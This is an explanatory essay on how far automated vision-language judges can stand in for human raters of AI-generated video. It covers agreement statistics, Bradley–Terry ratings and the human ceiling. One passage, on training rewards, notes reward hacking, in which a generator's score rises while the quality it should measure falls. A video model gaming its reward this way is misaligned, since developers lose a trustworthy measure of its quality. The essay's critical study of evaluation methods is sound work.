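# How far automated judges can replace human raters of generated video

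## Automated judges, human raters and ground truth

An automated judge is a program that scores or compares AI-generated videos in place of a person. The videos come from generators, which are models that turn a text prompt or a still image into a short clip. Developers constantly need to know whether the latest version of a generator is better than the last. Human raters can tell them, but raters are slow, cost money and disagree with one another, so learned models now do more and more of this work.

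To find out which of two video generators is better, a team might write several hundred prompts and run both generators on each prompt several times, because the same prompt gives a different clip on every run. Someone then has to watch the clips. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) counts 6,230 videos in a full run of VBench, a 2024 benchmark suite, or more than 12,000 for two generators.

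### How people rate video

The simplest protocol is a rating scale. For *Any Time, Any Space* (2026), a paper on generating long story videos, raters watched each film in full without knowing which method had made it, and scored it from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on six criteria. The mean opinion score is the average of the raters' scores.

Scales of this kind are coarse, and people use them differently. Inbasekar and colleagues asked seven annotators whether the winner of each comparison was slightly, clearly or much better than the loser. One annotator chose "much better" in 5.2% of comparisons, and another did so in 62.6%. A plain side-by-side choice avoids this problem because it records only which video won. It also picks up smaller differences. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the same annotators scored each video from 1 to 5 and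 marked each pair "A wins", "tie" or "B wins". When two videos had identical scores, annotators could still tell them apart side by side.

Side-by-side studies need some safeguards against careless or biased votes. *Event-Driven Video Generation* (2026) recruited 120 crowd workers and collected five votes per comparison. It required at least six seconds of viewing, included test videos that did not match their prompt in a tenth of the assignments, and excluded workers who missed more than a fifth of these tests. Inbasekar and colleagues labelled the clips "Video A" and "Video B", shuffled left and right for every pair, and locked the vote buttons for ten seconds. They compared all 15 pairs of six generators on 50 prompts, for a total of 750 comparisons and 2,696 votes.

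The Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into scores. It gives each generator $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. With two generators this takes one line. If A wins 60 votes out of 100, then $p_A/p_B = 60/40 = 1.5$. To get numbers that look like chess ratings, Inbasekar and colleagues compute

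$$\text{rating}_i = 1500 + 400 \log_{10}\frac{p_i}{\bar p},$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of all the strengths. Generator A then stands at about 1535 and B at 1465, a gap of 70 points. Only the gap carries information: adding 100 to both ratings would change no prediction. With three or more generators the model also draws on indirect evidence, so that A's record against C and C's against B both bear on A against B.

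The rating gaps between real generators vary widely. In the WorldJen votes, Google's Veo 3.1 Fast was rated 1614 and Wan 2.1 1.3B, a small open-source model, 1355. A gap of 259 points means that a voter prefers the Veo clip about 82% of the time, and a few dozen votes would have been enough to show that preference. LTX-2 and Hunyuan v1.5 are much closer, at 1479 and 1462. Their gap implies a win rate of 52.4%, and the 95% intervals around the two ratings overlap. Distinguishing 52.4% from 50% by two standard errors takes roughly 1,700 independent votes on this pair alone, and such close comparisons become more common as generators improve.

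*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares the cost of human and automated ratings on the same kind of item. Three people paid 12 dollars an hour, spending a minute each, cost 0.60 dollars per item. A judge running on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, cost 0.017 dollars and took two seconds. However, the items were short written rationales, and video takes more computation to judge. *VideoArgus* (2026) reports two minutes (0.033 hours) of processing on an Nvidia H100 to score one video. Annotators of driving videos for *WorldLens* (2025) averaged two minutes and eight seconds per rating, so an automated judge may be no faster than a person on a single clip. But renting a hundred processors for an afternoon is much easier than recruiting and training a hundred raters, and that probably matters more than the price of scoring any single clip.

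### What the programs compute

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) of 2018 is one of the early automated judges. A pretrained network turns each clip into a list of features. FVD computes the mean and covariance of these features for a set of generated clips and a set of real clips, then measures the distance between the two sets of statistics. This gives one number for the whole set, so FVD cannot score a single clip. A generator can also score well by matching the texture of real footage, even if objects in its videos pass through one another.

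VBench splits quality into dimensions and assigns a specialised tool to each. For example, it compares image features from frame to frame to check that a subject stays the same, and uses a program that estimates how pixels move to assess smoothness of motion. Its successor, VBench-2.0, replaced specialist detectors with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together and answers yes-or-no questions about each video.

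A third approach trains a model on human ratings to predict the rating of a new video. *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collected human scores on several aspects of 37,600 videos from 11 generators and trained such a model on them. VideoScore is now used mostly as a baseline, as in *RAVEN-Eval* (Jia, Qian and colleagues, 2026).

Later trained scorers follow the same plan with better data. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, trained a model to answer 64 yes-or-no questions about a video and then added up the answers with fixed weights:

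$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i \,\mathbb{1}[A_i = \text{yes}].$$

The weights come from a logistic regression on 1,795 pairs of videos with known human choices. Readers can see which answers raised or lowered the score, which they cannot do when a neural network outputs only a single number.

By 2026, many research groups no longer train their own scorer and instead prompt a general vision-language model, usually called a VLM judge, to rate videos. The judge receives instructions and frames from the video, and returns a score or a choice as text. *Loupe* (2026), on agents that make knowledge-heavy videos, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as its judge, and *Code2Video-Compass* (2026), a benchmark for videos that models produce by writing code, uses Gemini 3.8 Flash.

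An automated judge's results depend heavily on which frames and instructions it receives. Inbasekar and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash ten questions for each of up to 16 dimensions, with every question written for the particular prompt, and the model answered each on a scale from 1 to 5. They supplied 32 frames spread across the clip for composition or faithfulness to the prompt, and about twelve frames from the first two seconds for flicker and motion. A video's score is the average over questions and dimensions. The video with the higher average wins the comparison, and they then fit the Bradley–Terry model as they do with human votes.

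Jia and colleagues have three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) compare videos in pairs. Each model sees eight frames from both videos and a rubric for the task, and judges every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A pair counts for less if the preference flips with the order or if only one of the two verdicts is a tie. They then rank 20 generators using a variant of the Bradley–Terry model with an extra parameter for ties.

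Other designs break the judgement into small checks. *FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a multimodal language model to turn the prompt into separate propositions about what the video must show, and to derive more from the video itself, such as that an effect needs a cause. Object detectors, audio tools or the language model then produce confidence values for each proposition over the length of the clip. The program averages these values if the proposition should hold throughout, and takes the highest if it need only be true once. The language model then discards violations that a viewer would hardly notice, and the score is based on the remaining propositions, with a time stamp for each failure.

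The term "reward model" describes a job, and any of these programs can do it. A reward model is an automated judge whose score developers use to train a generator. Liu and colleagues built theirs from 182,000 annotated comparisons between videos by 12 generators. For a prompt $y$, a preferred video $x_w$ and a rejected one $x_l$, the basic training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w, y) - r(x_l, y)\big)\right],$$

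where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. This is Bradley–Terry again. Writing $r = \log p$ turns $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. The strengths now belong to single videos instead of generators, and a network predicts them for videos that nobody has rated. (Liu and colleagues preferred a version that also models ties, because the basic one often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators had called equal.)

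Training then changes the generator so that its average score rises, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the generator in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator before training, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A VLM judge can also supply a training reward. *VideoGen-Agent* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that operates video generators and other tools. Half of the agent's reward is a VLM's rubric score, and the other half is for valid output and sensible use of the tools.

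### Three uses of the same score

Developers use automated judges to rank generators, filter outputs and supply a training reward. A judge that is good enough for one of these uses may not be good enough for another.

To rank generators, the judge has to be right on average. If its errors on single clips are random, they largely cancel over several hundred prompts, and the better generator still scores higher. But adding more clips does not remove an error that always favours the same generator.

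Filtering clips requires a more accurate judge than ranking generators does. Jia and colleagues had each generator make three clips per task and used GPT-5.4-mini to pick the best, and only that clip counted toward the leaderboard. The judge has to choose between clips from the same prompt and generator, which tend to be similar, and being right on average across generators doesn't help it do that.

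A training reward needs a sensible score for every clip, and equal differences in score should reflect roughly equal differences in quality across the scale. It also has to stay accurate on videos that the generator makes only because the judge scores them highly. Reward hacking begins with these videos, as the score rises while the quality it should measure falls.

The best protocol depends on how the judgments will be used. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tests whether generators can predict how a scene will develop, recommends pairwise judging for choosing between close candidates and single-video scores for training rewards. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), which covers videos that agents produce through code, instead concludes that current judges are reliable enough to rank systems over hundreds of tasks, but that verdicts and rewards for single videos need further safeguards, such as agreement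 among several panels of judges.

### One clip, three answers

"The right score" for a clip can mean several things. The ground truth is the correct answer to the question asked about the video, if one exists, even if raters disagree with it. The human reference is the raters' score, usually an average or a majority vote. The judge score is the score the automated judge returned.

One of Li and colleagues' prompts shows how the three can come apart. It describes a 0.3 kg rubber ball that hits the edge of a 3 kg metal cube at 8 metres per second and sets the cube rotating. Conservation of momentum and energy puts a ceiling on the cube's speed after the impact:

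$$v_{\max} = \frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 8}{0.3 + 3} \approx 1.45 \text{ m/s}.$$

If the ball hits the cube's edge, the cube moves away even more slowly, because some of the energy goes into rotation. Suppose a clip shows the cube moving away at 4 metres per second. The collision is scored for physical correctness on a fixed scale: 5 if the cube's speed stays under the ceiling, 3 if it exceeds the ceiling by up to half, and 1 if it exceeds it by more. The ground truth is 1. Five people watch at normal speed, find the collision convincing, and give it 4.2 on average. A VLM judge, working from still frames, detects a smear in the ball's outline in one of them and gives the clip a 2.

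The numbers are invented, but the gap between the raters and the judge is realistic. *Co-Director* (2026), a study of generated video stories, explains a mismatch over visual quality in much the same way. In its account, people watching in real time overlook brief artefacts, while the model goes through the frames and lowers its score for them. In the example, the judge's score is closer to the truth than the raters' score, for a reason unrelated to the collision. A researcher with only the human scores as a reference would record an error of 2.2 points for the judge and none for the raters.

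The question about the collision could be settled by measuring distances and counting frames. That would not settle which of two sunsets is more beautiful, where human ratings may be the only reference available. The literature does not always distinguish human ratings from ground truth. Inbasekar and colleagues, for example, call the pooled preferences of seven people a "human ground-truth" rating. *AxE* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how a scene responds to an agent, includes recorded footage of what happened as ground truth, along with 1,360 blinded human annotations and the verdicts of a VLM judge.

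### The argument for substitution

He et al. made an early, brief case for replacing human raters. Their scorer correlated with human scores, and they concluded that it could stand in for human raters, both to compare generators and to supply feedback for training them. The full argument from correlation to replacement has four premises. If they all hold, a developer may use the judge's score wherever she would have used human ratings.

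1. The judge agrees with human raters, on the videos for which both have given a verdict.
2. Human ratings stand for what the developer wants to know, whether that is what viewers like or what is true of the video.
3. The agreement carries over to new kinds of video, including those from generators that did not exist when someone last checked the judge.
4. The agreement survives the use made of the score, even when a generator trains on it.

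## What agreement with human raters measures

The first premise of the argument for replacing human raters is that an automated judge agrees with them on videos both have rated. Published figures from 2026 range from 57% to 92% agreement. Some judges are better than others, but much of this variation comes from what researchers counted as agreement and which videos they compared.

### Five measures of agreement

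Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters, or a judge and the human reference, reach the same verdict. It takes no account of how often they would match by luck. Kim, Jang and Yoo (2026), in *AVENUE*, a benchmark for systems that edit video and sound together, had two annotators check the same 180 editing instructions for mistakes. The annotators reached the same decision on 90.6% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

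$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.690, which implies that $p_e$ was about 0.70. Two annotators who each approved a random 81% of the instructions without reading them would agree that often.

Basic kappa ignores how serious a disagreement is. It can also drop sharply when almost every item deserves the same verdict, even if the annotators rarely differ. Kim and colleagues therefore also computed Gwet's AC1, a related measure that is less sensitive to this problem, and got 0.865. For side-by-side choices with the left and right positions shuffled, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is twice the proportion of agreement minus one. For example, 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.84.

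When judge and raters give scores instead of choices, researchers usually report a correlation. For judge scores $j_i$ and human scores $h_i$, with means $\bar j$ and $\bar h$, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (j_i - \bar j)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (j_i - \bar j)^2 \sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}.$$

Pearson's correlation equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope and however far the judge's scores are from the human scores. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it also ignores the distances between scores. Mean squared error, the average of $(j_i - h_i)^2$, does penalise a judge that always scores a point too low. However, it can favour a judge that cannot tell any two videos apart, as this invented example shows.

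| | Human score | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.25 | 3.0 |
| Clip 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.25 | 3.1 |
| Clip 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3.2 |
| Clip 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 5.0 |
| Pearson | | 1.00 | undefined | 0.85 |
| Spearman | | 1.00 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Mean squared error | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

Judge A ranks and spaces the clips correctly but scores each one a point too low. Judge B gives every clip the same score, the average of the human ratings, which makes it useless for comparing them, yet its error is smaller than A's. Judge C has the smallest error and ranks the clips correctly, but it gives nearly the same score to the first three, which the raters placed 1.5 points apart.

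An automated judge can score videos far too low without this showing in its correlation with human ratings. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for videos made of several shots, uses a face-recognition program to check that a character keeps the same face from shot to shot. Videos that annotators considered fully consistent averaged only 51.5 out of 100. Huang and colleagues then raised the program's similarity values with an increasing function that maps 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.9. The Spearman correlation with human ratings barely changed, from 0.633 to 0.632.

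### Choosing between two videos

Item-level agreement is agreement on individual videos or pairs. The most favourable item-level results of 2026 came from two research groups that used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a VLM judge.

Li and colleagues tested Gemini because it had supplied the quality part of the reward for their video agent. They sampled 600 pairs of videos, 100 for each of six kinds of prompt. The videos came from Seedance 2.0, the strongest ordinary generator in their comparison, and from two versions of the agent. Three raters compared each pair on the requirement the prompt was written to test, such as whether a named character stayed recognisable. They did not know which system had made which video. Gemini scored each video separately on a rubric for the same requirement, and the video with the higher score counted as its choice. That choice matched the raters' majority on 92.0% of pairs.

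Agreement was well below the average in one category, specialised procedures such as a particular tai chi movement, where it was 72%. Agreement was 100% for prompts with several named subjects and for sequences of shots, 98% for a single named subject, 94% for collisions and falls, and 88% for the composition of a scene. The specialised procedures category had 100 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about nine points either way, so chance does not explain the difference.

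The 92.0% also includes a tie-break. When two videos received the same score, Li and colleagues showed Gemini both and required it to pick one. Training used the scores without this step, so the 92.0% applies to a slightly better-informed judge than the one that trained the agent.

*Loupe* reports a similar test on 300 pairs of five-second clips, with the same kind of tie-break. The prompts require facts that a generator is unlikely to have learned. In each pair, the same generator made one clip directly from the prompt and the other with a plan and reference images that the Loupe agent supplied after looking up the facts. Five raters chose the better clip on four dimensions and overall. Gemini's overall choice matched the raters' majority in 87.67% of pairs.

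Agreement hardly varied between the seven categories of prompt. It ranged from 85.71% to 88.89%, which with 42 to 45 pairs per category means 36 out of 42 and 40 out of 45. The dimensions differed more:

| What raters compared | Rater choices for Loupe | Minimum agreement from always choosing Loupe | Gemini's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual correctness | 89.00% | 81.7% | 90.00% |
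| Faithfulness to the prompt | 83.33% | 72.3% | 87.67% |
| Overall quality | 82.33% | 70.7% | 87.67% |
| Temporal dynamics | 75.33% | 59.0% | 85.67% |
| Aesthetics | 68.33% | 47.3% | 80.33% |

The third column is calculated from the second. Raters chose Loupe in 1,235 of 1,500 votes. Loupe received at most two of the five votes in any pair it lost, so it must have won at least 212 of the 300 pairs. A rule that always chose the Loupe clip would therefore match the majority on at least 70.7% of pairs. The true figure is probably higher, because the minimum requires Loupe to have won all its pairs by five votes to none and lost all the others by three to two.

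Gemini's 87.67% agreement is thus at most 17 points higher than that of a rule that ignores the clips' content. On visual correctness, where its agreement is highest, the advantage is at most 8.3 points. Gemini may have chosen Loupe for the same good reasons as the raters, but a judge could also have reached a high figure on these pairs by detecting a consistent sign of a Loupe clip, such as sharper lettering, and assessing little else.

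### How far apart the videos are

Gemini's agreement in the Loupe test rises with the share of raters who preferred Loupe, from aesthetics at the bottom of the table to visual correctness at the top. This is what one would expect of a judge with a fixed amount of error. Suppose that each score is the video's true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. The difference between two scores then has noise of standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. If the better video leads by a true gap of $\Delta$, the judge chooses it with probability

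$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of $2s$ gives about 92% correct choices, and a gap of $0.5s$ gives about 64%. The judge is exactly as noisy in both cases. A researcher who compares an old generator with a new one will report an excellent judge, while a colleague who compares two recent versions of the same generator will report a poor one.

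The gaps in the Loupe test were large. On the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100, the generator MiniMax-H3 scored 32.80 without Loupe and 70.67 with it. Seedance 2.0 scored 48.93 without Loupe and gained less from it. Raters preferred the Loupe version in 73% of choices for Seedance 2.0, compared with 89% for MiniMax-H3.

Kim and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on harder comparisons. For each of 60 edits to clips with sound, such as replacing an animal and the noise it makes, they collected the outputs of several editing systems, which gave 260 pairs. Thirteen people ranked the outputs. Kim and colleagues held out one person at a time and used the majority of the other twelve as the human reference. Gemini agreed with that majority on 73.6% of pairs, and the held-out people agreed with it on 79.2%.

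In the noise model, 92.0% corresponds to a constant gap of $2.0s$ and 73.6% to a gap of $0.9s$, so one judge could produce both figures without becoming less accurate. The tests also differ in other ways, since AVENUE requires the model to listen as well as watch and, for some questions, to compare the edited clip with the original. But people also found these pairs difficult, which suggests that small differences between the outputs account for a good part of the drop.

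Agreement also depends on whether judges are compared with individual people or with a majority. Individuals are noisier than majorities, so agreement with them is lower for judges and people alike. When Kim and colleagues compared each judge with individuals, their main judge, the open model Qwen3-Omni, scored 67.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.2%, and the weakest of the five judges, Audio-Visual-Flamingo, scored 56.8%. Pairs of people agreed on 71.1%, which is a rough estimate of the human ceiling, the highest agreement a judge can be expected to show.

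These percentages leave out some difficult pairs. When a judge gave two outputs the same score, Kim and colleagues had it compare them directly, once in each order, and excluded the pair if the result was still a tie or changed with the order. That probably raises the judges' figures, because a judge is close to guessing on these pairs. The comparison with people is still fair, since Kim and colleagues computed human agreement on the same remaining pairs and averaged it over the five judges.

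Sorted by human reference, the item-level results of 2026 look less contradictory:

| Source | Judge | Videos | Human reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Six kinds of prompt, agents and a generator | Majority of 3 | 92.0% |
| *Loupe* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Knowledge-heavy prompts, with and without Loupe | Majority of 5 | 87.67% |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Edited clips with sound | Majority of 12 | 73.6% (one person: 79.2%) |
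| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-Omni | Edited clips with sound | Individuals | 67.0% (one person: 71.1%) |
| Huang and colleagues | Combination of 11 metrics | Multi-shot videos | Individuals | 67.1% (one person: 77.0%) |

No row can stand for Gemini's accuracy in general. On RoboJudge-Bench, another test of video judges, the same model does much worse.

### From single videos to whole generators

System-level agreement compares a judge's ranking of generators with the human ranking. It is usually higher than item-level agreement because random errors cancel when scores are averaged. In the noise model, a judge is right on 64% of single pairs when the gap is $0.5s$. Averaging its scores over 25 prompts cuts the noise by a factor of five, and the judge then identifies the better generator about 96% of the time.

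Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on the same videos. They evaluated 14 systems on scripts that specify what each shot shows and when the video should cut. Their final score combines 11 metrics. Four come from a VLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, and the other seven use specialised tools to measure features such as cut timing and camera movement. To check the final score, three annotators compared 540 pairs of videos, each pair made by two systems from the same script, and chose the better video overall. A Bradley–Terry model turned their 600 judgements into a ranking of the systems.

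The ranking by final score has a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 0.90. But the video with the higher score is the one the human rater preferred in only 67.1% of the judgements that were not ties. One annotator's choice matches another's in 77.0% of cases, although this figure comes from only 74 comparisons.

Most of the individual metrics also agree with human raters more closely across systems than on single videos. Annotators rated videos from 1 to 5 on each of the 11 qualities. For physical plausibility, which Qwen3.8 judges from a checklist of failures, the Spearman correlation with these ratings is 0.31 on single videos and 0.66 across systems. For background consistency between shots, which Qwen3.8 also judges, the correlations are 0.39 and 0.85.

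Averaging does not help every metric. DeQA-Score, a trained scorer that assesses blur and other technical defects, has a correlation with human ratings of 0.40 on single videos and 0.31 across systems. With 14 systems, a correlation below about 0.54 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. One possible reason averaging does not help is that the scorer consistently favours the look of certain generators.

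The 0.87 correlation is for a combined score in which Huang and colleagues gave equal weight to visual quality, motion, faithfulness to the script and consistency between shots. The result depends on those weights. When they tried 20,000 random sets of weights, the median correlation with the human ranking was 0.83, and the middle 95% ran from 0.53 to 0.90. Equal weights did better than 83% of the random sets. Visual quality alone had zero correlation with human preference, but leaving it out lowered the combined score's correlation from 0.87 to 0.81.

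Some of the item-level figures may also be slightly too high, because Huang and colleagues chose several of their tools for agreeing best with human ratings of the same 218 videos they then used to report agreement. For example, they fitted the weights of their metric for the amount of motion to human ratings. The correlation is 0.68 on the ratings used for fitting, but 0.61 when they test each script with weights fitted on the others.

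### Six generators in the right order

A high correlation across systems can come entirely from easy cases. If half the generators are good and half are bad, a judge that can only tell the two groups apart will still correlate fairly well with human raters.

In the 2026 WorldJen study, Inbasekar and colleagues got a system-level result that looks even better than Huang and colleagues'. Their VLM judge put six generators in exactly the same order as human votes did, a perfect rank correlation. This is good evidence that the judge was not guessing, because six generators have 720 possible orders and a random ranking would match the human one with a probability of 1/720, or $p = 0.0014$.

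This agreement is weaker evidence that the judge can order generators of similar quality, because the human votes separate the six into only three tiers. Within a tier, the human order could easily change in another round of voting. LTX-2 and Hunyuan v1.5, for example, are nearly tied. Between 8 and 24 of the 720 possible orders keep the tiers intact, depending on how many generators are in each tier, so a random ranking would do so 1.1% to 3.3% of the time. A judge that could recognise only the tiers, and ordered the generators within each one at random, would match the full human order between 1 in 24 and 1 in 8 times.

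Huang and colleagues checked whether the agreement in MSBench came only from the gap between strong and weak systems by repeating their analysis on the nine leading systems. When they kept the strengths fitted on all the votes, the correlation rose to 0.97. When they refitted the human ranking on only the 241 judgements among those nine, it was 0.87, the same as for all 14 systems. The gap therefore does not fully explain the agreement, which makes MSBench's correlation more informative than WorldJen's perfect score, even though it is lower.

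Their ranking is not reliable for models with nearly equal scores. Kling 3.0 stayed in third place in all 2,000 resamplings of the scripts, but Wan2.6, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro scored between 71.0 and 71.1, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Neither the judge's scores nor a high overall correlation is a reason to prefer one of these three over another.

### Reliable rankings with unreliable scores

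Huang and colleagues also replaced the VLM judge with Doubao-Seed-2.1-lite, a model from a different developer, and rescored the four metrics that depend on the judge. They used the same prompts and videos, but halved the frame rate for three of the metrics. The old and new rankings by final score had a correlation of 0.996. Only Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro, which were 0.04 points apart, changed places. But the four rescored metrics carry only about 35% of the weight in the final score, and the other metrics' scores stayed the same, so a high correlation was already likely.

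The metrics themselves give a better idea of how far the two judges agree:

| Metric | Correlation between judges, single videos | Correlation between judges, systems |
|---|---|---|
| Events occur as scripted | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Background consistency | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Consistency of people and objects | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.26 | 0.82 |

The two models' rankings of generators on physical plausibility largely agree, but their rankings of individual videos hardly agree at all. At least one model must therefore be wrong about many individual videos. A developer comparing generators could use either model and get a similar answer, but the score for a single video would depend heavily on which model she chose.

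Rating scales add a problem of their own. Gemini scores each dimension in the Loupe benchmark as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the published score is the average of three calls. A single dimension can therefore take only seven values, and many pairs tie. The forced choice resolves ties for the agreement test, but the scores that go into the benchmark's averages stay as coarse as before. Huang and colleagues avoid most ties by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score. If $P(d)$ is the probability of the digit $d$, the score is

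$$\hat s = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{5} d\,P(d)}{\sum_{d=1}^{5} P(d)}.$$

A model that assigns equal probability to 3 and 4 then returns 3.5. This makes the scores finer and more consistent across repeated requests, but they can still be wrong. The low correlations between Qwen3.8 and Doubao were calculated from scores computed this way.

A direct test of a judge's score measures how far it is from the human score. *Loupe* does this for a different judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, which gives the agent's search and planning steps a credit between 0 and 2. Five annotators scored 100 steps, and the judge's credit was within 0.1 of the human credit in 91.8% of the 500 comparisons. However, these steps are recorded as text, so the model can judge them without watching a video.

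### What each kind of agreement supports

System-level agreement supports using a judge to rank generators if the test included generators about as close in quality as the ones a developer wants to compare. Huang and colleagues' combined score is therefore a reasonable way to order multi-shot generators that differ by several points. WorldJen's results show that its judge can place a generator in the right tier. Neither result justifies choosing between two systems whose intervals overlap.

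All four item-level studies built their pairs from the outputs of different systems, so none of them tests a judge on filtering clips from a single generator. Agreement on such clips is likely to be lower than these studies found, because the clips tend to be more alike. A judge can still be useful for discarding obvious failures, where the difference in quality is large, but a figure like 92.0% is too optimistic for choosing the best of three similar clips.

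A training reward depends on the size of score differences as well as their direction, and the percentage of correct choices doesn't measure their size. In Li and colleagues' training, the agent makes six attempts at the same prompt. The method subtracts the average reward of the six from each reward, then divides by their standard deviation. If the judge scores all six a point too low, the subtraction removes the error. But if the six attempts are equally good and the judge mistakenly scores one of them higher, that attempt ends up about two standard deviations above the average, whether the mistake was a tenth of a point or a whole point, and training pushes the agent toward it. To support using a judge's scores as training rewards, a study would have to compare them with human scores on several attempts at the same prompt, including attempts that people consider equally good.

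## Whether human ratings can serve as the standard

The second premise of the argument for replacing human raters is that their ratings measure what the developer wants to know. Agreement figures depend on this premise because they count every difference between an automated judge and the raters as the judge's mistake. But raters also disagree with one another, so some of those differences must be the raters' mistakes.

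### Why raters disagree

In the WorldJen study, two annotators who compared the same pair of clips chose the same winner 66.9% of the time on average. Inbasekar and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.273. This statistic is related to kappa and works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

One annotator, a co-author of the study, rated all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice in 89.7% of them. Lapses of attention would show up as changes between the two passes, so they account for about ten points of disagreement for this person. If the other annotators were equally consistent and everyone looked for the same things, any two of them would also agree on about 90% of pairs. They agreed on far fewer, so most of the disagreement probably comes from lasting differences in taste or criteria. However, this estimate relies on one person with a stake in the study, and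 the other annotators may have been less careful.

Raters disagree more when criteria are unclear. Do and colleagues asked three annotators whether the checks that their program, FVScore, derived from prompts and videos were faithful to their source. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.64 for requirements that the prompt stated explicitly and 0.44 for unstated ones. When the same annotators rated the completeness of each set of checks from 1 to 5, alpha fell to 0.43 for stated requirements and 0.36 for unstated ones.

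Raters still disagree when they have detailed guidelines. For *Video-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as its judge, ten annotators followed several pages of instructions, and four of them rated each video. One instruction covers ambiguous scenes. If one generator answers the prompt "bathroom" with a full bathroom and another shows only a sink and a mirror, raters should take the full bathroom as the standard. But a rater who hasn't yet seen the full bathroom has no reason to mark the other video down. Agreement between raters (alpha) averaged 0.52 over nine qualities, ranging from 0.63 for imaging quality to 0.37 for whether the action matched the prompt. *Video-Bench* attributes the low agreement on matching the prompt to raters who reward attractive videos that show the wrong thing.

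Expertise should matter most for questions that need specialist knowledge, such as whether a tai chi movement is correct. Its effect on general preferences is less clear. In the WorldJen votes, an outside annotator with a background in mathematics agreed with one of the video experts on 76.0% of pairs, well above the group average.

The protocol also affects how much raters appear to disagree. Inbasekar and colleagues offered no "tie" button, so annotators had to guess when two clips looked equally good. Suppose 30% of pairs look equally good and people agree on 90% of the rest. Forced choices would then give 78% agreement (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 90%). If everyone could press "tie" and did so on exactly those pairs, agreement would be 93%. Few video studies put the same clips through two protocols, so the size of such effects is hard to judge. In one that did, by Liu and colleagues, annotators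 could see differences side by side that their scores did not show.

### The human ceiling

Disagreement between raters limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose each rating is the video's true score plus a random error of the rater's own. "True score" here means the average over all the raters a researcher might have recruited, and it may differ from the ground truth. The reliability $R$ of a single rating is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between videos:

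$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(e)},$$

where $T$ is the true score and $e$ the rater's error. If raters' errors are independent, $R$ is also the correlation to expect between two raters. A perfect judge would return $T$ itself, and its correlation with a single rating would be $\sqrt{R}$. With a reliability of 0.55 that is 0.74. The remaining variation is noise, and no judge can predict it.

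Averaging several raters cancels some of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $n$ ratings:

$$R_n = \frac{nR}{1 + (n-1)R}.$$

With five raters and $R = 0.55$, this is 2.75/3.20, or 0.86. The ceiling rises to $\sqrt{0.86}$, or 0.93.

Suppose a judge has a reported correlation of 0.72 with human ratings. If the researchers compared it with single ratings, its estimated correlation with the true score is 0.72/0.74 = 0.97, which is almost perfect. If they compared it with the average of five raters, the estimate is 0.72/0.93 = 0.78. Another human rater should correlate with that average at 0.69 (0.74 × 0.93), so in this case the judge is slightly better than one person but far from perfect. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *AltRA-Test* about accuracy against a majority vote. Individual people don't always match the majority either,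 so a reader needs to know how often they do to tell whether a judge's score is good.

The *Video-Bench* results show how much the correction can matter. The judge is GPT-4o, and the clips come from seven text-to-video generators. The table treats alpha as the reliability of a single rating.

| Quality | Alpha between raters | Ceiling with four raters | Judge's correlation with raters | Correlation divided by ceiling |
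|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Action matches the prompt | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Motion effects | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

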